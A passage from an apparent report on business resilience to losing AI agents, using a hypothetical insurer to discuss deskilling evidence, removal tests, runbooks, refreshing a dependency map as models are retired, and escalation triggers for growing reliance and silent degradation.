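The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

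The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations performed without AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

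Critics doubt that the AI caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier or more tired doctors could have missed more growths. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

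Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the extra work, which they attribute mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022. One of their results also fits Osmani's explanation. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% when they had worked unaided before. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the AI, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

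In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating.

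A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

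| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. These doctors also had many months of ordinary practice between the two periods, and any improvement from it could have hidden a loss.

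The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a drop in performance may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would be good for medicine but would help less in an outage, when staff were using the AI the day before. An insurer that would breach its tolerance after three days can't wait months for its staff to recover.

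Other medical evidence is thin. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) defends a long observational study in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline, but those doctors also used AI throughout, and the reply urges caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Colonoscopy and claims handling both rely on experienced people to notice things that are easy to miss. But the doctors still carried out every examination, with the AI only marking suspicious areas, while the insurer's handlers no longer settle ordinary claims. The handlers could therefore lose more skill than the doctors did, and the medical studies can't show how much more.

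### Evidence from office tasks

Experiments on other tasks are easier to interpret because researchers assigned access to AI at random, but most lasted less than half an hour. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the group that lost the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for a group that had never had help.

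The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. When they repeated the experiment with a fairer method and 585 participants, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the group without AI solving 77%. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect who they were. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than most employees do.

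Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, used a task much closer to office work and found no such harm. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several sources and answer a manager's email about a business problem, with pay that depended on performance. Some had an AI assistant for this task, but everyone answered the follow-up questions without one. Those who had used the AI did no worse than the rest, and among participants with less education they did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Heavy users of the AI did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves. But the follow-up was about the same business problem, so it tested what people had understood and remembered and didn't show whether they could solve a new problem alone.

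Results from other tasks are less favourable. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a randomised trial found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The gap may exist because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that the recent experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

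The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,179 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers resolved 14% more issues per hour with the assistant. According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had during outages, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

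Those workers still answered every customer themselves, so the finding would be a fair guide for a firm whose agents only advise. It would be a poor guide for a firm whose agent settles cases alone, because employees can't learn from suggestions that go straight to the payment system.

Losing an AI tool also changes how people work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to keep a diary while going without language models for four working days. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. They also accepted lower standards in their writing and postponed some jobs until the study ended. The diaries suggest what to look for when a team loses its agent, but they can't show how common such reactions are, because six of the ten participants were students and the researchers had selected people who depended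 heavily on these tools.

None of these studies followed office workers after an agent had done their whole job for a year. To find out whether its own staff could take over, an organisation has to have them try doing the work without the agent.

### How to run a removal test

Baer recommends what she calls a "kill test". A firm chooses its most critical AI supplier and simulates losing it in a staging environment, a copy of its systems that serves no real customers. With some preparation added, the test has six steps:

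1. **Set the scope.** The insurer should remove the language model and not just the claims agent, because the invoice reader uses the same model.
2. **Prepare to stop.** Staff write down what they expect to fail, name someone who can end the test, and check that they can restore access quickly.
3. **Revoke access.** An engineer disables the API key, the credential that lets the firm's software call the model.
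4. **Watch for 48 hours.** This is Baer's figure, and it gives overnight and next-day jobs time to run.
5. **Record the effects.** Baer lists what breaks, what silently degrades, and any errors that the firm's incident plan doesn't cover.
6. **Restore and compare.** Staff bring the model back, clear the backlog, and correct the dependency map wherever their predictions were wrong.

The silent effects need the most attention in step five. At the insurer, the claims agent would stop with an obvious error, but the fraud screening program might keep running without the agent's codes and pass every claim as low risk. Someone has to compare its results with a normal day's to catch this.

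A staging test puts no customers at risk, but it mainly tests software. It can't show how many claims staff would clear without the agent, so the insurer also needs a live test. If staff cleared 400 claims a day, two days without the agent would add 1,600 claims to the backlog, two-thirds of the tolerance. If more than 800 claims were already waiting, the test would breach the tolerance.

A smaller live test would be safer. The insurer could switch the agent off for one region with a tenth of the claims, and give that region a tenth of the staff. If those staff clear 40 of the region's 120 daily claims, the estimate of 400 is about right. Borrowing colleagues from other regions would inflate the result, since nobody would be free to help in a real outage.

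Live tests carry other risks. If an engineer revokes the key while the agent is halfway through a payment, a handler may pay the same claim again. Revoking the key may also stop another program that uses it. Staff under pressure may paste claims into a personal AI account, which hides the lost capacity and exposes customers' data. The insurer can reduce these risks by letting the agent finish its open cases first, although this may not be possible in a real withdrawal.

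Even a well-run 48-hour test would probably miss the finance forecast, which uses the agent's estimates only once a month. It also can't show how tired people would be in a second week without the agent, or whether temporary staff would be available if rival insurers lost the same model. Staff who know that the agent will be back on Thursday may put off difficult cases, as the diary participants did, so the insurer should count postponed work as well as finished work.

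Revoking the key also tests only what happens when the agent is unavailable. To rehearse a loss of trust in the agent, the insurer could leave it running but withdraw its right to pay, then count how many of its settlements people can check and approve each day.

VentureBeat reports no results from firms that have run Baer's test, so its value for AI agents is still a matter of expert judgement.

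### Runbooks and drills

Besides testing whether people can take over when an agent is removed, a company can give them a runbook with instructions for doing so. In *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to write one for each critical process that depends on agents. It should state when to switch to manual work, each step to follow, the credentials needed, the main and backup contacts, how long the work should take, and when to return to the agent.

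AWS warns most strongly against storing the runbook in a system that fails along with the agent. It recommends keeping the runbook in an independent location, with offline copies for the people on call. It also warns against procedures that only one or two employees know how to carry out. At the insurer, for example, only one handler might still remember how to value a flooded kitchen.

AWS suggests clear triggers so that operators don't lose time debating whether to switch. Its examples are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage of five minutes. These triggers would detect a crash but not an agent that underpays claims without producing an error.

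AWS recommends that staff talk through the steps in a tabletop exercise every quarter and carry them out in a full drill, away from the live system, every six months. It gives no evidence for these intervals. A team with high turnover would probably need drills more often, because new recruits may never have done the work by hand.

A more demanding proposal covers chemical plants, where AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings. A plant would have to prove that its staff could run it safely for 72 hours with every AI tool off. It would measure operators' error rate, the share of staff who have taken part in a drill, and how long operators take to stabilise a unit by hand, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. Console operators could switch the AI off as soon as an agreed condition was met, without waiting for a specialist team. When the AI came back on, it would only advise at first,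 while operators ran the unit themselves and compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

The proposal is untested. Its main illustration is an invented exercise in which operators expect to stabilise a distillation column within half an hour but could need much longer, and one of them has never run the column without the AI. Chemical plants have independent safety systems that can shut a unit down in seconds, so a plant can fail the 72-hour test and still be safe. An insurer has no comparable way to stop safely, because customers keep sending claims.

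The measurements would still work well in an office. The insurer could require its staff to clear 400 claims a day for three days, with no more errors than the agent makes, and record how many staff have ever done this.

### What spare capacity is worth

Spare capacity costs money every year, while a long outage may never come. As a rough guide, the capacity is worth paying for if its yearly cost is lower than the yearly chance of an outage multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

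Suppose the insurer wants to raise its manual capacity from 400 claims a day to the 720 it needs for a five-day replacement. If each handler clears 20 claims a day, it needs 16 more handlers. At £45,000 each, they would cost £720,000 a year. Without them, the backlog would reach 4,000 claims after five days, 1,600 above the tolerance.

If the insurer expects such an outage once in ten years, the extra handlers would have to prevent a loss of £7.2 million each time, or £4,500 for every claim above the tolerance. Paying a windscreen claim late doesn't do that much harm. If outages came every two years, the figure per claim would fall to £900, which might be a reasonable estimate of the harm to a family waiting to repair a flooded house.

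Training staff from elsewhere in the company would be much cheaper. If 16 of them practised claims handling for one day a month, at £200 a day, the cost would be £38,400 a year. With one outage in ten years, they would need to prevent a loss of only £240 per excess claim to cover that cost. They would probably work more slowly than full-time handlers, and their own departments would have to manage without them during an outage. On practice days, they could settle a sample of the agent's recent claims without seeing its answers, which would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes.

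The comparison so far covers only outages, but the same people would also make it easier to stop the agent when a fault is only suspected. If a fault made the agent overpay each of its 1,000 daily claims by £100, each day's delay in stopping it would cost £100,000. Stopping one such fault four days earlier would save £400,000, slightly more than ten years of practice would cost.

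## How often to refresh the map

The insurer's grades, fallback figures and test plans all rely on a map that was correct when last checked. The link between claims settlement and the claims agent was last confirmed on 14 October 2026. Since then, the supplier may have changed the model, a manager may have raised the agent's payment limit, and some handlers may have left.

### Dates, events and logs

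An organisation can review its map on fixed dates, review part of it after certain events, or update it continuously from logs.

| Way of refreshing | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Slow changes that nobody reports, such as fading skills | Anything that happens between two reviews, until the second one |
| Review after a listed event | Large, recognisable changes, within days | Gradual changes, and events that nobody passes on |
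| Continuous updating from logs | Changes in models, tools, permissions and volume, within hours | Whether staff could take over, how much a link matters, and work outside the logged systems |

Suppose the surveyor whose account runs the photo agent resigns in November. A quarterly review would find the problem in January, weeks after IT had closed her account and the agent had stopped. Logs would show the failure only after it had happened. But if the personnel department told whoever maintains the map about every upcoming departure, the insurer could move the agent to another account during her notice period.

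Someone has to check for informal uses on a schedule, because neither an event nor the logs would reveal them. For the finance forecast, that means regularly asking the finance manager what goes into it.

Most organisations will therefore need all three. An annual review is the legal minimum for some financial firms and a reasonable backstop, but on its own it is far too infrequent for processes that use commercial AI models.

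### How quickly models change

Google released four versions of its Flash model between 19 May and 2 September 2026. One of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out on 13 August, and by 8 October Google was sending all requests for it to version 3.8. A customer's program would have kept running, but on a different model. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, to a replacement on 15 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. Google warns that the replacement may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make each request slower and more expensive.

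Other providers' models last longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company retired in 2026, about 12 to 25 months after the dates in their names. The earliest retirement dates for another fifteen are in 2027. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account of a company's own migrations, reports a similar pace, with a forced change of model roughly every 12 months in every product built on the old one.

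Notice periods vary by provider and by type of model:

| Provider | Minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, perhaps two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: three months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days, ending 9 March 2026 |

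OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. A 2024 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models, longer than Anthropic gives now. None of these promises helped in June, when a government order made two models unavailable within hours.

Quarterly reviews are too infrequent to catch every 60-day notice of a model's retirement. If notices arrive at random, about a third will begin and end between two reviews 91 days apart, so the reviewer would learn of the retirement only after the model had gone. With annual reviews, the share is more than four-fifths.

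Some changes come without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap test for detecting them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses where programs reach a model) and asked for one token back. The probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

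They estimated 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at another host, Chutes. Some of these changes may have made no difference to users, since a shift can come from new hardware or software as well as from a new model. But customers can't assume that a model is unchanged because its name is. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a firm's compliance documents may therefore describe a different model from the one its provider now serves.

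### How much of the map is out of date

Search engines have long had a similar problem, because they store copies of web pages that other people keep editing. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out a formula for how current such copies are on average. The same formula suits a dependency map.

Suppose each link changes at random at an average rate of c times a month, and someone checks it every τ months. The chance that it is still correct t months after a check is e^(−ct). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of links that are up to date, and the rest are out of date:

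average share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−cτ))/(cτ)

With c = 0.1, a link changes once every ten months on average:

| Interval between checks | Average share out of date | Share out of date just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 5% | 10% |
| Quarterly | 14% | 26% |
| Half-yearly | 25% | 45% |
| Annual | 42% | 70% |

The rate of 0.1 a month is invented for illustration, but it falls between the rates implied by the changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 0.18 a month for Fireworks and 0.07 for Chutes. The last column assumes that the firm checks every link on the same day. If it checked a twelfth of the map each month instead, the share out of date would stay near 42% all year rather than rising to 70%.

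A firm can estimate its own rate from two successive maps. If a share p of the links changed in t months, then:

c = −ln(1 − p)/t

Suppose the insurer's full map had 200 links in July, and 52 of them had changed by October. Then p is 0.26 and c is −ln(0.74)/3, or about 0.10 a month. Dividing 0.26 by three would give 0.087, which is too low because a link that changed twice counts only once. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.13.

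The reviewer should count only changes in the business itself, not corrections to the map, such as when the October review fixes a mistake made in July or finds a link that existed all along. The formula leaves out new links that nobody has recorded yet, so the map as a whole will be less accurate than the table suggests.

### Where random change is a poor assumption

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption by downloading about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. It fitted the times between changes well, at least for pages that changed neither very often nor very rarely. Business dependencies may behave differently, for three reasons.

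Changes to AI models come in clusters. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, three of its variants, o3 and o3-pro on the same day, 11 December 2026, so a firm that uses several of them will have many links change at once. The formula can still give the right long-run average, but the map may be nearly perfect or badly wrong on any given day.

The dates of many changes are also known in advance. If a supplier has announced a retirement for 11 December, the firm should check the affected links before that day and again just after it, even if no regular review is due.

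Links also change at different rates. A process might keep the same owner for years while its model changes every few months. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates how much of the map is out of date and doesn't show which part, so it makes sense to estimate c separately for models, permissions, owners and fallbacks.

Links change at different rates, so a schedule has to set how often to check each one. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every item equally often always keeps more of a copy up to date than checking each item in proportion to its rate of change. A check on an item that changes once a day keeps the copy right for longer than a check on one that changes nine times a day. For a realistic mix of web pages checked once a month on average, they estimated that 57% of copies would be current under equal checking and 12% under proportional checking. The best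 possible schedule would keep 62% current, partly by not checking the fastest-changing pages.

For a dependency map, this means people shouldn't spend time tracking details that change every week, since software can read those from logs. The result also assumes that every item is equally important, which isn't true of the insurer's links. Cho and Garcia-Molina's preliminary work suggested that an item twice as important should be checked more often, though not necessarily twice as often.

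### Events that should force a review

An event review can be short because it covers only the links that changed and whatever relies on them. When the insurer's language model changes, the reviewer starts with the claims agent and the invoice reader, then follows the arrows back to claims settlement, fraud screening, the finance forecast and the staff's fallback.

| Event | How the firm can find out | What to check again |
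|---|---|---|
| New model version | Gateway log, supplier's release notes | Quality on past cases, and every other program that uses the model |
| New tool or permission | Identity system, change requests | What the agent can now do, and whether anyone can undo it |
| New user of the output | Database query log, interviews | Criticality, and whom to warn about changes |
| Shift in volume | Process event log | Share of volume, and time until the backlog breaches the tolerance |
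| Staff cut, or a key person leaving | Personnel department | Fallback capacity, the link's owner, and agents that run under the person's account |
| Supplier's notice | Shared mailbox, supplier's website | Every link to the product, and the time needed to replace it |

Saúl Varela's article for Risk and Resilience Hub would also support refreshing the map after changes to an agent's instructions or the data it draws on. He recommends recording the system's last trusted state, including the model version and instructions. With that record, a reviewer can see what has changed without relying on the owner's memory.

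Suppliers can add tools to an agent, as can the firm's own developers. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent that it hosts for customers. The new version had new tools for finding and searching files, and Google was due to shut down the old one 18 days later. A customer's list of what the agent could do would have been wrong as soon as the customer switched.

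A change in volume can matter even when the agent handles it easily. If claims rose from 1,200 to 1,500 a day and the agent settled all the extra ones, nobody would notice a problem. But if the agent failed, staff could still clear only 400 a day, so the insurer would reach its tolerance in 2.2 days instead of three.

### Notices that arrive and change nothing

Developers often act late on supplier notices that a model is being retired, even though these seem the easiest events to act on because they come with a date and usually a recommended replacement. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved a program off a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown.

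Longer notice clearly helped only when it was very long. For models with 60 to 76 days' notice, 79% to 97% of the changes came late. With about six months' notice, the range was still 59% to 97%. The share was much lower, at 14%, only for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice. Developers had to rewrite code to move off it, which may have made them plan ahead.

A late change didn't always mean that a program had broken. People who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a live program and 45% as planned work with no mention of a failure. The GitHub projects also include many that no business relies on, and Kim's search terms included an error message for missing models, which would tend to turn up repairs. Even so, projects with many followers were no more likely to make the change on time than those with few. Experience didn't seem to help either. Among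 85 projects affected by more than one retirement, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards.

Sometimes the retirement notice never reached anyone who could act on it. Providers email the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's two services for Claude set their own dates. The map should therefore record how the firm accesses each model, and notices should go to a shared mailbox.

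A retirement can also go unnoticed after it happens. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's coders examined, the program had hidden the error. One such program, which identified dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Notices about models that the firm doesn't use yet can matter too. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google blocks new access to a model a month before retiring it. If the insurer had listed a model as its fallback but never connected to it, the insurer would lose that fallback a month before the model's official retirement date.

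### Intervals for different fields and tiers

The following intervals are a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested. Software does the daily and weekly checks, and people do the rest:

| What to check | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and retirement date | Daily | Daily | Weekly |
| Permissions and tools in use | Daily | Weekly | Weekly |
| Share of volume | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
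| Whether the owner still works there | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
| Who uses the output, and for what | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Annually |
| Fallback capacity | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Annually |
| The tier itself | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Annually |

These are the longest gaps the firm should allow between checks. A listed event brings the next check forward, and an overdue check on an important link can itself be a reason to escalate.

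Levy and Berger also recommend setting the frequency of checks by criticality, because frequent checks find problems sooner but cost more and produce more false alarms. Tier 3 may need an exception because its dependencies have no workable fallback, even though they do little harm if they fail. A firm might check every six months that no important service has started to use them.

The proposal saves a lot of staff time. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 200 links are in Tier 1 and 30 are in Tier 2, and each check takes a person half an hour. The proposal requires 40 checks a year for Tier 1, 60 for Tier 2 and 160 for the rest, or 130 hours in total. Checking every link by hand each month would take 1,200 hours a year.

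The human checks can be less frequent partly because what they cover probably changes more slowly. If fallbacks and uses of the output changed at a rate of 0.03 a month, the average share out of date would be 4% with quarterly checks, 8% with half-yearly ones and 16% with annual ones. The insurer would need to measure the rate before relying on these figures.

### When reviews become form-filling

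Frequent reviews can easily become a formality. A claims manager who has to confirm 40 links every quarter will soon tick "no change" without looking. The map then shows recent dates beside old information, which is worse than showing the old dates because nobody thinks to question an entry that looks current.

Software can do most of the routine checking. A program can confirm from last night's traces that the agent still calls the payment system, and it can read the machine-readable shutdown date that OpenAI attaches to its models. The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 14 cents a year for each endpoint at GPT-4.1's price, compared with $146 or $332 for the two older methods they tried. The test works only if the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway service, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

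However, software can't judge how much a link matters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that even with tools that detect changes in a model's output, a firm still has to decide which changes are relevant to its work and how much deviation it can tolerate. A query log can show that finance downloaded the damage estimates, but not whether the forecast would be useless without them. The claims manager should get a few questions of this kind and none about facts that a log can confirm.

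The wording of the questions also matters. A manager can easily answer yes to "Is the fallback still valid?" without checking, but has to look something up to answer "How many claims did your team settle without the agent last month, and who settled them?"

The insurer can also test whether its reviews work. Right after a review, almost none of the links should be out of date. If a colleague rechecks 20 newly confirmed links and finds four wrong, the owners are probably confirming links without checking them. Another warning sign is an owner who reports no changes for two quarters while the logs show new permissions and rising volume.

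The automated checks also need testing. Levy and Berger point out that an AI system used to audit agents can be affected by the same model changes and broken tools as the agents. Even a simple script stops working when someone renames a log field, and the lack of reports then looks the same as a week with no changes. The insurer could have the script send a report every day, even when nothing has changed, and could make a harmless change to a test agent once a month to confirm that the script reports it.

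## Signals and thresholds that should trigger escalation

An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, for referring a dependency to a named person with authority to act. It is meant to prevent cases where an up-to-date map shows that a dependency has become riskier but nobody acts. Without a trigger, a claims team, for example, has to decide in the middle of a busy week whether a slight rise in errors is worth a difficult conversation with management.

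### One decision or the whole dependency

Companies use "escalation" to mean two things. An agent escalates a decision when it passes a single doubtful case, such as a claim with a suspicious invoice, to a person. A firm escalates a dependency when it asks management whether the agent should keep settling such claims at all.

A firm can use logs it already keeps to design rules for escalating individual decisions. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) does this with a public log of 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events from a multinational's purchase-to-pay process, which runs from ordering goods to paying for them.

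They described each point in a case by the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice had to match a goods receipt, the amount of money, and whether a person or a system had acted. This gave 668 combinations, or states. For each state, they counted what had happened next. Their rule sends a decision to a person if any of these conditions holds:

- The log has fewer than 50 examples of the state.
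- The next step is too hard to predict.
- The sums involved are too large.

They measured unpredictability by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of past cases that took each possible next step. If the same step always follows, the entropy H is 0. Two equally common steps give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. After someone changed an order's approval, H was 3.2 bits, so the next step was about as uncertain as a choice among nine equally common steps.

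Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. It escalated whenever the rule required and otherwise took the most common next step. They counted a step as correct if it matched what had really happened:

| Entropy limit | Agent's own steps that were correct | Cases where every step was correct or escalated | Cases finished correctly with no escalation | Decisions sent to people, per case |
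|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68% | 56% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 2.0 bits | 64% | 50% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2.25 bits | 62% | 45% | 23% | 1.9 |

A looser limit saves people work but lets more mistakes through. The pass rate also depends on whether a firm counts steps or cases. In the full log, 72% of steps passed the rule at a limit of 2 bits, but only 50% of cases passed at every step. At 1.5 bits, the figures were 53% and 7%. Much of the difference came from a few busy junctions, such as recording an invoice, that most cases go through.

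The percentages are a poor guide to modern agents because the simulated agent had only the most common step to go on, while a real one can read the invoice. A mismatch also isn't always a mistake, since an employee may have had two acceptable ways to proceed. The method is more useful for estimating how much work an agent will leave for people. At 2.3 escalations per case, a process with 1,000 cases a day would send people 2,300 decisions daily.

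If the firm doesn't have enough reviewers for the escalated cases, it will be tempted to loosen the escalation rule, and management should know that this means accepting more errors. The escalation rate is therefore worth tracking as a sign of whether the firm's dependence on the agent is still sound. It may rise because unfamiliar cases are arriving, or fall because somebody has changed the rule.

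### Growing reliance

The simplest triggers use fields already on the map. The insurer could escalate if the agent's share of claims rises five percentage points above the 83% on the map, if another important service begins to use the agent's results, or if anyone raises the agent's £2,000 payment limit.

The trigger should compare an agent's current share with the level management last approved, not with last month's. A trigger set at a rise of five percentage points in a month would never detect an agent whose share rose by two points a month, even after a year, when the total rise would be 24 points. For Tier 3 dependencies, which do little harm but have no fallback, any use by an important service should trigger escalation.

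Reliance can also grow where people still approve every decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can review it. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, and repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire.

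A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may be right or the reviewers may be experienced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often. The insurer would learn more by planting 20 wrong recommendations among the real ones each month, with payment on them blocked. It would escalate if reviewers missed more than two.

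### A weakening fallback

The most important trigger for the fallback goes off if the backlog would reach the impact tolerance before the insurer could restore the service, because the fallback is then too weak. The hypothetical insurer would reach its tolerance in three days but needs five to replace its model, so this trigger would go off on the day the insurer adopted it. A firm with more time could add an early warning for when the time left before a breach falls to one and a half times the restoration time.

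A process counts as restored only once its work is correct again, even if the software is already responding. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026), by the chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that a system brought back before anyone has validated its behaviour has not recovered. If the insurer needs five days to connect a new model and two more to test it on past claims, its restoration time is seven days.

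Another problem, Saúl Varela writes in an article for Risk and Resilience Hub, is that manual procedures usually assume the system's earlier output was right, so staff who take over from a faulty agent inherit its errors. If the insurer's agent had been wrong for five days, staff would have 5,000 settlements to recheck. At five minutes each, this would take about 417 hours, and the only people able to do it are also needed to clear new claims.

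A failed removal test should always lead to escalation. So should an overdue one, because an untested fallback may be no better than a failed one, though the insurer could allow 30 days' grace. The insurer should also test the stop control. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested a kill switch, they found AI services they couldn't stop immediately and had to isolate step by step.

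### Suppliers, shared dependencies and gaps

Some supplier events, such as a retirement notice, a new model version or a public threat to cut off supply, can be detected without measurement. Leach would treat a provider's change to a model's behaviour as a change to the customer's own production systems, which calls for evaluation and, for high-impact uses, approval. For retirements, the insurer could escalate when the remaining notice is less than twice the time it needs to switch. If switching takes seven days, the threshold is 14 days, which leaves time for one failed attempt.

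A firm shouldn't wait for the supplier to confirm a change before escalating. Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 model endpoints hourly and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

Concentration triggers can be simple counts. One of the Financial Stability Board's indicators is the number of critical services that rely on one provider. Similarly, the insurer could escalate when a third important service starts to rely on the same model. It needs a stricter rule for fallbacks and should escalate when even one shares a model or host with the agent it replaces. The staff's invoice reader already meets this condition.

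Gaps in the map are also triggers, since nobody can judge an unexamined risk. Varela wants every process that depends on AI to have a named owner, who answers for what the AI may do, how people monitor its output and who can suspend it. The insurer might escalate when a Tier 1 link has had no owner for five working days, or when a human check is more than 30 days overdue.

### Silent degradation

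Falling quality is the hardest signal to measure because the agent keeps running. Shelby compares this decline to "grey failure" in computer networks, where a component is neither fully working nor fully broken.

In his example of the lender with a new group of customers, the credit-scoring model's calibration fails. The model estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and it is well calibrated if about 5% of the applicants it gives a 5% risk go on to default. Among the new customers with that score, perhaps 9% do.

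Shelby's remedy is to monitor the inputs and the calibration of the outputs, and to define in advance how much miscalibration counts as failure. Loans take months to go bad, but by monitoring the inputs the lender could see within days that the share of applicants under 25 had doubled.

Varela suggests that process owners start by asking how they would know if the AI's outputs were incorrect for 24 hours. The insurer has two main ways to find out, and they catch different faults.

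**Reference cases** are past cases with known answers that the firm runs through the agent repeatedly. Shelby calls them challenge or canary sets. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results suggests that the agent, its model or its tools have changed. Reference cases would not help Shelby's lender, because its model has not changed and would give the old cases the same scores as before.

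**Sampled checks** compare the agent's recent decisions with a person's. Because they use current cases, they can reveal problems caused by new kinds of customer as well as by a change of model. The sample has to be random, and the checker should decide before seeing the agent's answer. These checks are slower and more expensive. If each takes five minutes, 200 a day take about 17 hours, which is more than two full-time handlers can do. They also keep those handlers in practice.

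### How well the checks work

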